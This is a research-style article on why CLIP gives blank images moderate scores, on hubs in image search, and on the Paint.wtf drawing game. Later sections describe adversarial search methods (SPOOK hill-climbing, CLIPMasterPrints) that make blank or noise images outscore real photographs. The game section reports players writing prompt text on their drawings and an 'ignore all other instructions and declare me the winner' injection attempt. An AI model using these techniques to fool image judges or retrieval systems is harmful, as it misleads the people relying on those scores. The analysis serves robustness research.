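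Levi and Gilboa offer a possible reason for differences in the shared part. They define an image's conformity as its average cosine similarity to the other images in a reference set. Conformity correlates almost perfectly with the image's cosine similarity to the centroid of all images (0.9998 on MS-COCO), so an image with high conformity lies close to that centroid.

Common subjects are expected to lie near the centroid. A photograph of an ordinary street, for example, may fit dozens of the captions that the training loss counts as wrong. Placing it near the centroid gives it a moderate similarity to many captions, which limits the penalty for the "wrong" ones that fit.

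In a simulation with 1,000 random vectors, Levi and Gilboa found that the average vector was much more similar to the others when the vectors' centre was away from the origin. When they centred the vectors on the origin, the average vector was hardly more similar to the rest than the most extreme one was. In CLIP, shifting the images towards the origin reduced the loss for pairs that the model matched correctly and increased it for pairs that it got wrong. The total loss was lowest near the images' position after training.

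A blank image could be an extreme case of an image that fits no caption better than any other, which would put it near the image centroid. On the MS-COCO figures above, an image pointing exactly along the image centroid would have an average similarity of about 0.22 with the captions, compared with about 0.15 for a typical photograph. High conformity alone could therefore make a blank image score higher than most mismatched photographs.

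However, the evidence that plain images have high conformity is inconsistent. Levi and Gilboa write that high-conformity images tend to contain less information, and that many have large uniform backgrounds or repeated structures. Low-conformity images often contain text or collages. But a caption under their examples suggests that low-conformity images contain little information. Levi and Gilboa report no conformity scores for blank images.

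Gupta and colleagues' measurements suggest that the white canvas does not have high conformity. Its average cosine similarity with photographs is at most 0.312, well below the 0.47 that photographs average with each other in OpenAI's CLIP. If photographs are about as similar to each other in the OpenCLIP model that Gupta and colleagues used, the white canvas is less typical than an ordinary photograph. This evidence is inconclusive because the two figures come from different models and picture collections.

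The two results needn't conflict. Conformity measures closeness to the image centroid, while the baseline score depends on closeness to the text centroid, so a white canvas may be an unusual image and still point partly towards the text centroid. In the constructed example, the blank image's remaining 0.95 could point away from most photographs without changing its score of 0.18.

### Typical and atypical images after whitening

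Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*, developed a more detailed measure of how typical an image is. Cosine with the centroid treats all directions alike, but image embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Whitening corrects for this. It subtracts the image centroid μ and then applies a matrix W that gives every direction the same variance and removes the correlations between them:

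$$y=W(x-\mu),\qquad \log P(x)=-\tfrac12\left(d\log 2\pi+\lVert y\rVert^2\right)$$

Here x is the embedding before CLIP scales it to length 1, and d is its number of dimensions. The second formula holds if the components of the whitened vector follow independent normal distributions. A longer whitened vector then means a less likely image. Betser and colleagues calculated W separately for images and texts, using MS-COCO.

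Whitening also shows that the original space is one-sided, in that the side opposite the photographs doesn't correspond to natural pictures. Betser and colleagues reversed the direction of photographs' embeddings and used an image generator to turn the results into pictures. In the original space, this produced blocky noise in which 55.5 percent of the colour values were close to the darkest or brightest possible, compared with 4.2 percent in natural images. After whitening, the reversed embeddings produced natural-looking images.

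Adding more speckle noise to ImageNet photographs made their whitened vectors longer, which means the images count as less typical. Pure noise is probably less typical still. That would fit its lower baseline score if the embeddings of typical images also point more towards the text embeddings, but Betser and colleagues didn't test whether they do.

The likelihood that whitening would assign to a white canvas is harder to guess. Captions became more likely when Betser and colleagues removed names and places, so less detail can make an input more typical. But removing all the nouns separated the damaged captions almost completely from the originals. A picture of an empty room might resemble a caption without names, while a white canvas might be closer to a caption without nouns.

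The formula also makes the likelihood look more exact than it is. If the vector's 768 numbers were independent and normally distributed, its length would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, but Betser and colleagues measured 3.94 for images. Their theoretical value of 3.96 uses the measured average length, so its closeness to 3.94 is not a test of normality. Levi and Gilboa had earlier called the normal distribution a crude approximation for whitened CLIP. The scores also depend on the reference collection. Whitening the same MS-COCO images with statistics from Flickr8k, another set of captioned photographs, gives likelihoods that correlate at only 0.69 with the originals. The measure is better suited to ranking images than to estimating how probable any one image is.

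Anyone can check a blank white image with *CLIP Latent Space*, a public web tool that calculates conformity and whitened likelihood for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. These scores would show whether the image is typical for that model, but not how close it lies to the text centroid.

### Whether training data is responsible

One conjecture is that CLIP learned to place blank images near the text centroid because the web contains many of them. When a picture fails to load, a website may show a plain placeholder next to its caption. If these placeholders entered the training data, nearly identical images would have appeared with captions about many different subjects.

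The loss suggests what would happen to a placeholder image paired with an unrelated caption. When the model picks a caption for the placeholder, equal scores with all the captions are safest, since any of them could be the right one. This removes the part of the score specific to each caption but doesn't constrain the part shared by all of them. When the model picks an image for the placeholder's caption, the placeholder can only do better by scoring higher with captions in general. That also makes its score compete more strongly with the right photograph's score for every other caption in the batch.

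In a batch of 32,768 pairs, these two pressures would roughly balance when the placeholder's probabilities with all the other captions add up to about 1, or about 1 in 32,768 each. Below that point, raising the shared part still helps the placeholder. The natural logarithm of 32,768 is 10.4, so at a logit scale of 100 the placeholder would score about 0.10 less than a matching photograph. Doubling the batch size would change this gap by less than 0.01.

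The white canvas scores 0.09 less than matching photographs with the ImageNet prompts, close to the predicted amount, but 0.16 less with the Flickr30k captions. The calculation assumes that the encoder can place the blank image wherever the loss is lowest and that the captions paired with it are random. Under these assumptions, placeholders could produce a baseline of roughly the right size, but so could other causes.

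Plain backgrounds in the training images might also contribute. Online shops often photograph products against white, and their captions cover thousands of different objects, so the encoder may associate a white background with captions in general. This could explain why white images score higher than noise, which is rare as a background. It doesn't readily explain why black images score higher than white ones in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

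A third possible explanation doesn't depend on blank images in the training data. Part of the encoder's output may be much the same for every picture, and the output for a featureless image might contain little else. The cones in untrained networks make this plausible, but they don't show that this shared part would point towards the text embeddings after training.

The first useful measurement would compare a white canvas, a black canvas, noise and several thousand photographs, using one model and one set of prompts. It would record each image's cosine similarity with the text centroid and with the image centroid. This would show whether blank images are more similar to the text centroid than ordinary photographs are, and whether conformity predicts that similarity.

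Testing whether the training data is responsible would require new models. Researchers could train one group on data with blank pictures, placeholders and plain backgrounds removed, and a second group on data with the same number of randomly chosen pairs removed. Models on the scale of those in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* might be enough. Each group would need several random initialisations, and the comparison should use the difference between a blank image's shared part and the average photograph's, since the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. If the difference were clearly smaller in the group trained without plain images, the training data would be at least partly responsible. If it stayed the same, the encoder's design or its training on ordinary pictures would be the more likely cause.

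## Images competing for one prompt: search results and drawing games

A white canvas gains nothing from its baseline score when CLIP chooses a label for it, but it does gain when it competes with other images for the same prompt. Each image then has its own shared part, v·m, and the differences between these parts don't cancel. For a prompt t = m + e, image a leads image b by

$$a\cdot t-b\cdot t=(a-b)\cdot m+(a-b)\cdot e$$

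The first term doesn't depend on what distinguishes this prompt from others. On the ImageNet averages from Gupta and colleagues, it gives the white canvas a 0.020 lead over dense noise in a typical search, although neither image shows anything the prompt describes.

Suppose that a library holds 1,000 photographs of different things and one blank image, and that, as in the constructed example, a matching photograph scores 0.28, the blank image 0.18 and every other photograph 0.12. A search for any of the 1,000 things returns the right photograph first and the blank image second. A search for something the library lacks returns the blank image first.

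A blank image is much less successful in a large library because real photographs of the wrong thing vary in score. Suppose their scores are normally distributed with an average of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.03 (also invented figures). A blank image at 0.18 then beats about 97.7 percent of them. In a library of 100 photographs, only two or three wrong ones rank above it, so it appears near the top of the results. In a library of 100,000, about 2,300 rank above it, and few people would scroll that far.

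### Hubs

An image that appears in the results of unusually many searches is called a hub. Hubs are usually measured by k-occurrence, which *NeighborRetr* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the number of times an item appears among the k nearest neighbours of other items. Hubs have far higher counts than other items, and antihubs appear in very few lists or none. The problem also occurs outside CLIP. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which presents software for reducing it, mentions odd music recommendations as one result.

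Hubs are common in high-dimensional spaces because the distances between points become very similar there. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) gives an example with 300 dimensions, in which no two points are less than 20 apart and most are about 25 apart. These figures fit a standard normal distribution, for which the typical distance is 24.5 and the standard deviation of distances from a typical point is only about 0.9. A point 10 percent closer to the centre than usual is typically 23.3 from the others, so it is closer to an average query than over 90 percent of the other points are.

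In two dimensions, a point near the edge of the data often has neighbours right beside it, closer than any point at the centre. In 300 dimensions no point has such close neighbours, so the small advantage of being near the centre can decide which point is nearest. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) calls this bias spatial centrality and notes that it grows with the number of dimensions. *GICDM* (2026) found that as the dimension of normally distributed data rose, the most frequent neighbours became more dominant and a larger share of points were not neighbours of any other point.

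Researchers disagree about whether high dimension is enough by itself to produce hubs. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) cites one account in which hubs result from the data's intrinsic dimension, meaning the number of directions in which the data really vary, and another in which they result from steep changes in density, for example at the edge of the data. It also reports that in data with several clusters, hubs tend to form near a cluster's centre.

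Text-to-image search compares text queries with candidate images, so an image benefits from being close to the text centroid. For this case, Lin and colleagues define an item's centrality score as its average similarity to items of the other kind. For an image compared with a set of prompts, this is v·m, the same quantity as the baseline score of a blank canvas.

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, show that an advantage unrelated to the query can create hubs, though their candidates are labels and their queries are images. They shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other along the vector g between the two centroids. With a shift of strength α, the score of image x with label t becomes

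$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t+\alpha g)=x\cdot t+\alpha\,x\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t-\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

When labels compete for one image, only the first and third terms can change their order, and the third gives each label a fixed bonus or penalty. Sato and colleagues used ten image collections to test a shift strong enough to make the centroids coincide. Labels with a larger bonus tended to receive more predictions (average rank correlation 0.74) and to replace more labels that had been correct before the shift (0.78). The formula is only approximate here because they scaled the shifted embeddings back to length 1. When images compete for one label, the third term cancels and the second gives each image a fixed bonus or penalty.

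### How common hubs are in image search

*Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) searched MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned videos, using people's descriptions as queries, and counted how often each video appeared in the results. A few videos came up extremely often and others never did, and this happened with each of several models, including one built on CLIP. *Balance Act* (2023) found hubs, items that come up for many different queries, in searches for images, videos and sounds.

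Lin and colleagues made a similar count for CLIP, recording how often each image appeared in the top 15 results on ECCV Caption, a test set that allows several correct images per caption. A few images appeared very often, and many appeared rarely or never. Relevant images mostly had lower counts, so the biggest hubs were largely wrong answers.

*MINER* (2026) ran 8,231 text queries on 3,248 images using SigLIP 2, a newer model of the CLIP family, and counted how often each image appeared in the top ten. If all images had appeared equally often, each would have appeared about 25 times. The biggest hub appeared 212 times, and 1.6 percent of the images never appeared.

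Even that hub appeared in only 2.6 percent of the searches. No image in the collection came close to appearing in every list, as the blank image does in the constructed example. A blank image might not become a hub at all in such a collection. With the invented distribution above, it would rank about 75th out of 3,248 in every search, ahead of nearly 98 percent of the images. It would never reach the top ten, which would make it an antihub. A typical hub probably has a high shared part and enough content to fit some of the queries well.

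Hubs account for a large share of CLIP's search errors. *TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested caption searches on MS-COCO and found that 41 percent of the misses by OpenAI's ViT-B/16 landed on hub images. The median over 21 CLIP models was 28 percent. The paper also looked for directions in the embedding space along which high-scoring wrong pairs agree more than right pairs do. The two strongest were close to the common mean of the embeddings and to the modality gap. This is fairly direct evidence that what the embeddings have in common helps wrong images outrank right ones. Those directions also carry useful information, since removing them made the search results worse on every model.

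*Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) found that hubs became sharply more dominant when queries were degraded, for example with random noise. That would make sense if the noise mainly weakens the part of the scores specific to each query, so that the ranking depends more on the part shared across queries.

No one appears to have published a k-occurrence for a blank image. The closest substitute is the artwork test by Freiberger and colleagues, in which the noise image would have come second or tied for second in four of the ten title searches, and never first.

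### Paint.wtf

Paint.wtf, an online drawing game from early 2021, is a much larger contest between images for the same text. Roboflow, a company that makes computer vision tools, built it with another company, Booste, shortly after OpenAI released CLIP. Roboflow (2021), in *How We Built Paint.wtf*, explains how it worked:

1. The makers wrote ten silly prompts, and the language model GPT-2 produced thousands more from them. A person checked the results. Examples include "a giraffe in the arctic" and "a shark in a barrel".
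2. A player drew the prompt in the browser, with a tool similar to Microsoft Paint.
3. CLIP compared the drawing with the prompt, and the game ranked all the drawings for that prompt by cosine similarity.

The game collected more than 150,000 drawings. Some prompts attracted thousands of entries, including 10,187 for a raccoon driving a tractor. Others attracted far fewer: in *Artist's Statement* (2021), a discussion of the game on the forum MetaFilter, players report placing among 335, 69, 40 and four entries.

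The ranking depended on raw cosines, so an entry's shared part counted in full. The exact text that CLIP received may also have mattered. For that prompt, Roboflow (2021) gives the text as "illustration of a raccoon driving a tractor" in *Experimenting with CLIP and VQGAN to Create AI Generated Art*. Gupta and colleagues measured the white canvas's baseline score with prompts that begin "a photo of a", and the score could be higher or lower with "illustration of".

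### From raw scores to a scale of 0 to 100

The game's makers have given three different ranges for CLIP's scores. In the talk *120k players in a week*, Nelson (2023), one of Roboflow's founders, first gives a range of about 0.13 to 0.45 across 200,000 drawings, and later one of about 0.08 to 0.48 across more than 20,000. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, its range can't be wider, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The code in Roboflow's account of the game uses 0.15 to 0.40, with a comment that these are roughly the worst and best values observed.

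Roboflow's article on generated art reports an average top score of 0.370 across the 21 prompts with at least 1,000 entries. The best raccoon on a tractor scored 0.425, and the best drawing without any writing, an elephant on top of a house, scored 0.441. A drawing of a Utah hunting licence had the highest score of all, 0.460, but lost places on the leaderboard because it contained text. These records are higher than the score of any photograph paired with its caption in a sample of a million images from the photo site Unsplash.

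Because the differences between raw scores look small, the code stretches them for display. For a cosine s, it shows

$$100\times\frac{s-0.15}{0.40-0.15}$$

and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 100 with 100. The table applies this scale, and equivalent scales for Nelson's two ranges, to the ImageNet averages from Gupta and colleagues and to the best raccoon drawing.

| Image | Raw cosine | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.48 |
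|---|---|---|---|---|
| White canvas, ViT-B/16 | 0.176 | 11 | 14 | 24 |
| White canvas, ViT-B/32 | 0.203 | 21 | 23 | 31 |
| Black canvas, ViT-B/16 | 0.189 | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Dense noise, ViT-B/16 | 0.156 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| White canvas with random dots, ViT-B/16 | 0.138 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Matching photograph, ViT-B/16 | 0.267 | 47 | 43 | 47 |
| Best raccoon drawing | 0.425 | 100 | 92 | 86 |

The numbers are only illustrative, because the ranges come from the makers' experience with OpenAI's CLIP, while the averages for canvases, noise and photographs come from OpenCLIP models.

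Stretching the scores can make a blank canvas look much worse without changing its rank. With ViT-B/16, the white canvas has 66 percent of the matching photograph's raw score, but 23 percent of its displayed score on the 0.15 to 0.40 scale and 52 percent on the widest one. The narrow scale also hides differences between scores outside its range. The dotted canvas shows as 0, as would any lower score. The raccoon at 0.425 and the elephant at 0.441 both show as 100. Roboflow used an image generator guided by CLIP's score to produce a picture that scored 0.564 for the raccoon prompt, and it would also show as 100.

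A displayed score is also hard to interpret when its scale isn't stated. During the talk, a volunteer drew "a gorilla gardening with grapes" on paper, and the highest number Nelson noticed on the screen was about 34 percent. As a raw cosine, this would be close to the average winning score in the game. On the code's stretched scale, it would mean a cosine of about 0.235, only 0.03 above the white canvas's average with ViT-B/32. The stretched scale is more likely, because Nelson later says the stretching made the demonstration clearer.

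### Writing the prompt instead of drawing it

Players soon discovered that they could write words on the canvas. For the raccoon prompt, Nelson compares a drawing that ranked 586th of 10,187 (top 6 percent) with an entry containing only the written phrase "a raccoon driving a tractor", which ranked 81st (top 1 percent). The top-ranked entry combined a picture with the word "tractor".

A MetaFilter player noticed the same thing with the prompt "living in a van down by the river". A stick figure with the words "river" and "van" ranked in the 40s, while a sparse drawing of a vehicle and a blue line ranked around 2,400th. These comparisons aren't controlled tests, since the entries differ in more than the written words. But their results are consistent, and Roboflow notes that researchers have documented the same weakness in CLIP elsewhere.

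A written phrase should raise the specific part of the score for the prompt it matches, whereas a blank canvas depends mainly on the shared part. The words have to be relevant, though. Another volunteer in Nelson's demonstration wrote an instruction to ignore all other instructions and declare him the winner, and he lost to the drawing of the gorilla.

The makers responded with a penalty for handwriting, which was in place by early February 2021 (Hayden, 2021, *Let artificial intelligence judge your drawing skills with Paint.wtf*). The game compared each drawing with both the prompt and the text "An image that contains handwriting", and deducted points if the drawing matched the handwriting text better. Roboflow had to tune the rule carefully because some good drawings, such as one of a monster on the cover of *Vogue*, contained harmless text. The write-up of Nelson's talk mentions another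 published version of the penalty, which subtracts the drawing's similarity to written letters from its similarity to the prompt.

The penalty compares one image with two texts, so it can detect writing but not a blank canvas that ranks high because of a high shared part. The game's filter for indecent drawings made the same kind of comparison, blocking any drawing that matched a text such as "A drawing of nudity" better than the prompt. Two MetaFilter players complained that it had flagged their drawings of sharks. This may be because a crude drawing has such a small specific part with either text that small differences between the texts decide the result, but nobody appears to have checked.

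### Colour and simple drawings

Players also believed that colour helped. One MetaFilter player finished in the middle for a shark drawing, then discovered the colour tools and came first and second with other prompts. The subjects and the competition had also changed, so this doesn't show that colour helped. During the talk, Nelson filled the background of a gorilla drawing with green, expecting CLIP to associate green with gardening. The drawing ranked fourth, but there was no version without the green to compare it with.

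The idea is plausible because CLIP matches flat colours with words much as people do. A green background could increase the specific part for a gardening prompt and also change the shared part for every prompt. Separating the two effects would require scoring the same drawing on several backgrounds with related and unrelated prompts.

The evidence on simple drawings is mixed. A rather primitive picture ranked first for "Man who eats a lot of fish", which Roboflow presents as a sign that CLIP understands sparse illustrations. One MetaFilter player kept a drawing of an elephant in a shark cage deliberately minimal to find out which shapes and colours were enough, but doesn't give its rank. Another, after seeing the top entries for a dinosaur parked on an elephant, joked that players needed "ANTI-art-lessons". But the sparse van by the river did poorly. A simple drawing can still show its subject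 clearly, so we can't tell from a high rank how much of the score comes from the subject and how much from the empty background.

New entries that borrowed from successful ones also did well, which led someone else to suspect that CLIP gave higher scores to things it had already seen. Nothing in Roboflow's description suggests that the model learned from the drawings. Even without learning, an element that raises one drawing's cosine similarity to the prompt can raise another's when it is copied.

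### Blank entries on the leaderboard

At least one player complained about blank entries. On the Product Hunt page for *paint.wtf*, where the makers announced the game, a user named Thomas wrote that the AI sometimes ranks "blank or one-colour backgrounds very high" and may place random things above drawings of the prompt. Brad Dwyer, another Roboflow founder, replied that the team had adjusted the model a couple of times the day before to fix some of this. Dwyer had already mentioned players who submitted irrelevant content. Neither gave a prompt, score or rank for a blank entry, and the other discussions and accounts of the game covered here don't give a rank either.

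The geometry implies that a blank canvas would rank above poor drawings and below good ones, and the makers' figures roughly support this. Their lowest scores, 0.13 or 0.08, are well below the white canvas's average of 0.18 to 0.20 in the OpenCLIP models, and the average winning score on popular prompts, 0.370, is far above it. The makers haven't published how the other scores were distributed, so we can't tell whether a blank canvas would beat 10 percent of the drawings or 80 percent.

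A blank canvas could still rank very high on some prompts without beating any good drawing. A prompt with only a handful of entries might not have any good ones. The canvas colour might also suit the prompt, as yellow might for a banana tree. And players sometimes drew the wrong thing. The reviewer in Byteside's *compete to convince this ai youre the best artist* (2021) misread "pinata" as "panda" and warned that such a mistake would probably lead to a low rank. A blank canvas might well beat a panda on the "pinata" leaderboard. It might also beat a random scribble, if pen strokes lower the score as random dots do.

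Roboflow could settle the question by scoring a white canvas and a set of single-colour canvases against each prompt, then ranking them among the drawings it collected, both before and after the handwriting penalty. The 21 prompts with at least 1,000 entries would be the most informative, because a high rank there couldn't be due to a lack of competition.

### More recent games

*I made R/place for LLMs*, by ekvanox, describes AI Place, a version of r/place in which language models replace the human players. The models look at a shared canvas and write code that changes its pixels. CLIP's ViT-B/32 scores the canvas against a text such as "Pixelart of" followed by the day's theme, and the site saves the highest-scoring snapshot each day.

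The snapshots compete to match one text, as the drawings in Paint.wtf did. If the canvas starts empty and the models' first marks lower its score, a nearly empty snapshot could keep the highest score until a model paints something recognisable. ekvanox doesn't report such a case, but says the models often misplace things or paint over earlier progress. In an earlier version, each model placed single pixels, and the results were noise or, at best, groups of similar colours.

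Some designers no longer rely on a single CLIP score. In a game that gosu94 (2026), in *Image prompt game with multi-signal CLIP/HSV/HOG scoring*, presents, players see a target picture and write a prompt that should make an image generator reproduce it. The final score combines several comparisons:

- CLIP compares the player's prompt with the target, the generated picture with the target, and the prompt with the generated picture.
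- A colour histogram measures how far the two pictures use the same colours.
- An edge comparison measures whether lines and shapes run in similar directions in similar places.

gosu94's reason for the extra signals is that CLIP alone can overrate a picture that has the right subject but looks wrong. They should also count against a blank picture, which has no edges and only one colour, unless the target is nearly blank itself. The CLIP comparison between the two pictures might work the other way, because the white canvas scored higher with photographs than with prompts, so the game would need a separate baseline for that signal. gosu94 says that the combination reduced obvious false positives but gives no figures, and asks for known failures to test.

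Another drawing game, *Evined Draw*, uses ChatGPT instead of CLIP to score drawings. Its maker explains on Product Hunt that the game asks ChatGPT to rate each drawing from 1 (unrelated to the topic) to 5 (nearly perfect). The scale therefore has a defined score for irrelevant drawings, which raw cosine similarity lacks. A blank canvas should get a 1 if ChatGPT follows the instruction.

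## Images optimised to beat real photographs

A plain white canvas scores well below photographs that match the prompt, but a computer can raise its score by searching for small changes. Gupta and colleagues ran such a search with a method they call SPOOK. Their edited canvases scored higher on average than matching photographs, although a person sees only a white square with a few hundred coloured specks.

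Fooling images predate CLIP. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used genetic algorithms to make pictures that fooled image classifiers, and Freiberger and colleagues credit them with introducing the idea. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) fooled ImageNet classifiers by changing at most about 2 percent of the pixels in a blank canvas. An attacker can target any text with CLIP, because it isn't limited to a fixed list of categories as these classifiers are.

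### Searching for one prompt

SPOOK uses a simple form of hill-climbing. It starts from a white canvas of 224 by 224 pixels and a target prompt, then repeats these steps up to 50,000 times:

1. Pick at random one of the canvas's 150,528 colour values that hasn't changed yet.
2. Replace it with a random value between the darkest and the brightest possible.
3. Score the new image against the target. If the score has risen, keep the change permanently. If not, undo it.

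The search needs only the scores, not the network's weights. With ImageNet prompts, it kept about 440 changes per image, less than 1% of those it tried. Running it on 1,000 prompts took about 2.4 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or 8.5 seconds per prompt.

The table shows the average results for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and for DINOv3, an image-only encoder. The targets for DINOv3 are again the average embeddings of each category's photographs.

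| | OpenCLIP, ImageNet prompts | OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | DINOv3, ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited canvas | 0.331 | 0.351 | 0.537 |
| Matching photograph | 0.267 | 0.340 | 0.580 |
| Target ranked first of 1,000 | 94.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Target in the top five | 98.5% | 95.8% | 94.9% |
| Colour values changed | 0.29% | 0.28% | 0.61% |

With the ImageNet prompts, the edited canvas scores 0.065 higher than the average matching photograph. At a logit scale of 100, a softmax over two images with those scores would give the canvas odds of about 640 to 1. With the Flickr30k captions, the gap is only 0.011, which gives odds of about 3 to 1. With DINOv3, the edited canvas has a lower mean score than the photographs but a higher median (0.637 against 0.610), because most of the searches succeeded and a minority went badly enough to pull the mean down.

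The rankings in the table compare 1,000 targets for one image, so they show that a classifier with 1,000 labels would usually give the edited canvas the intended label. An image search would compare the canvas with individual photographs, but the table gives only the photographs' average scores. A canvas that scores higher than the average photograph of a spaniel may still rank below the highest-scoring ones.

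The effect appears in more than one version of each model. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 ranked the intended ImageNet prompt first in 91.3 percent of cases. Among the DINOv3 models, the success rate fell as model size increased, from 96.5 percent for the smallest to 72.5 percent for the largest.

### Why the starting canvas matters

Random specks lower a white canvas's score, so the gain must come from choosing the specks to suit the target. The gain also depends heavily on the background. Gupta and colleagues repeated the search with the same ImageNet prompts, starting from a black canvas and from dense noise.

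| Starting image | Score before | Score after | Target ranked first | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White canvas | 0.176 | 0.331 | 94.1% | 0.29% |
| Black canvas | 0.189 | 0.260 | 35.3% | 0.11% |
| Dense noise | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.1% | 0.03% |

The black canvas starts with a higher score than the white one but ends with a much lower one, so a high baseline score doesn't mean an image is easy to optimise.

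Gupta and colleagues suggest that a plain canvas works as a carrier because the edits make up almost everything visible on it, whereas on dense noise they compete with the background. This could explain why noise does so badly, but not why black does worse than white. The size of the edits doesn't explain that difference either, since replacing a white or black value with a random one changes it by half the full range on average in both cases.

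The failure on noise also reflects the search method, which changed one value at a time and may be too weak. Freiberger and colleagues started one of their searches from random pixels and reached scores above 0.5 with a method that adjusts every pixel at once. They attacked a different CLIP model, but their result suggests that a random starting image is not an obstacle in itself.

The results also depend on the kind of target. When Gupta and colleagues targeted image embeddings in OpenCLIP instead of ImageNet prompts, the average score doubled from 0.312 to 0.623, but the intended target ranked first in only 27.8 percent of cases. They suggest that a text has a broader region around it that a search can reach. Even a large rise in the score doesn't guarantee that the intended target will rank first, because the scores of competing targets may rise too.

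### Do the specks resemble the target?

The specks might form a faint picture of the target that people can't make out. To test this, Gupta and colleagues gradually blended the white canvas into the edited canvas, and then the edited canvas into a matching photograph. They measured the score along the way.

The score rose during the first blend. It often dropped sharply once the photograph began to mix in, and recovered only when the image was almost entirely the photograph. If the specks had formed a faint image of a dog, adding a photograph of a real dog should have raised the score. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the edited canvas and the photograph get their high scores from different features.

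This is plausible, but blending also makes the specks fainter and replaces the plain background they seem to depend on, and these changes would lower the score too. The test also didn't include a blend of two matching photographs, which would have shown how much blending alone lowers the score.

### Other models and small changes

The edited canvases work almost only on the model they were optimised for. Canvases made for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 put the intended prompt first only 1.1 percent of the time on ViT-B/32, and canvases made for ViT-B/32 did so 0.4 percent of the time on ViT-B/16. Some of the effect does carry over, since the median ranks were 176 and 321 out of 1,000, compared with about 500 for a random guess. Between OpenCLIP and DINOv3, the success rate was below 1 percent in both directions.

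Ordinary image processing also removes most of the effect. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 64 of the ImageNet prompts.

| Change to the edited canvas | Average score | Target ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.336 | 93.8% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 0.230 | 14.1% |
| Slight blur | 0.219 | 18.8% |
| Shrinking to half size and enlarging again | 0.215 | 14.1% |
| Cropping to the central 90 percent | 0.202 | 4.7% |

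With 64 prompts, 14.1 percent is only nine successes, so the small differences between the rows mean little. After each of these changes, the average score is still above the plain white canvas's 0.176 but below the matching photographs' 0.267. A compressed canvas might therefore still outscore some mismatched photographs, but it would usually score below matching ones. JPEG compression has an even stronger effect under DINOv3, where it lowered the average score to −0.032, almost exactly where the untouched canvas started.

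Most of these images would no longer outscore real photographs on a website that compresses or resizes every upload. But the search did not test whether its edits would survive such processing, so a different search might produce images that hold up better.

### One image for many prompts

Freiberger and colleagues set a harder goal, which was a single image that outscores the right photographs for many captions at once. They call such images CLIPMasterPrints. For a set of captions C, they look for the image x with the highest minimum score:

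$$\max_{x}\;\min_{c\in C}\;s(x,c)$$

Each step of the gradient-based searches changes the image to raise its lowest caption score, which may belong to a different caption from one step to the next. Maximising the average would be less suitable. An image that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 with three captions has a higher average than one that scores 0.4 with each, but it would lose to real photographs for the third caption.

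Freiberger and colleagues searched in three ways:

- **Gradient descent** starts from random pixels and uses the network's weights to calculate how every pixel should change. It ran for 1,000 steps and produced an image that looks like noise.
- **Black-box search** needs only the scores. An evolutionary algorithm proposes lists of 7,056 numbers, and the decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns each list into a picture. With about 31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds, it scored roughly 560,000 pictures.
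- **Projected gradient descent** starts from an existing picture and may change each colour value by no more than 15 on a scale from 0 to 255. It also needs the weights, but the result still looks like the original picture with some odd patterns.

They first used the ten artwork titles from the earlier test, in which the correct paintings scored 0.27 to 0.33. The gradient-descent image scored 0.54 or 0.55 with every title, and the projected image scored between 0.45 and 0.49. The black-box image scored between 0.32 and 0.38. It scored higher than nine of the ten correct paintings and tied with *Las Meninas* to two decimal places.

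For ImageNet, Freiberger and colleagues optimised each fooling image to match 25 categories. They then counted how many validation photographs from those categories scored lower than the fooling image on the prompt for the photograph's own category, and repeated the count for the 975 categories they had not targeted.

| Search method | Photographs outscored, 25 targeted categories | Photographs outscored, 975 other categories |
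|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Black-box search | 97.92% | 74.02% |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.76% | 88.63% |

ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per category, so the targeted categories contain 1,250. One of these photographs scored higher than the gradient-descent image, three scored higher than the projected image and 26 scored higher than the black-box image. These counts are stronger evidence than the SPOOK averages that an irrelevant image can outscore matching ones, because they come from comparing it with each photograph separately.

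Adding more targets weakened the effect only gradually. Average scores stayed fairly high for images that targeted 100 categories, and even those that targeted all 1,000 scored at least as high as most real photographs.

The attack also worked when Freiberger and colleagues ran new searches on a CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder, on SigLIP and on BLIP, another image-text model. The fooling images scored about as high as real photographs on the ResNet model and clearly higher on the other two. SigLIP's sigmoid loss brings its scores closer to an absolute scale, but evidently doesn't stop fooling images from outscoring photographs. Each model got its own images, so these results don't show whether one image would work on several models.

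### Why one image can fit so many captions

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the images' success on untargeted categories to similarities in meaning, because ImageNet contains many related categories, such as breeds of dog. To test this, they made images that targeted half of the terms under "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" or "musical instrument". The untargeted terms usually scored only slightly lower than the targeted ones.

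Another possible explanation is that the text embeddings share a direction. If v is an image's embedding and m is the centroid of a set of captions, the image's average score over those captions is v·m, the part of its score that is the same for every caption. Since v has length 1, this average can't exceed the length of m.

The MS-COCO captions have an average cosine of 0.51 with each other, so their centroid has a length of about 0.71. An image whose embedding pointed along the centroid would have an average cosine of 0.71 with thousands of captions about different things, more than twice what a matching photograph usually scores. Optimising an image to match 25 prompts also moves its embedding towards the component that those prompts share with all the other captions.

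Both explanations may be right. The gradient-descent image for the artworks scored only 0.24 with the caption "Random noise image", less than half its score with the titles, so it doesn't score equally highly with every text. But this is only one caption, and the ten titles all have the same form, the name of a work in quotation marks followed by its artist.

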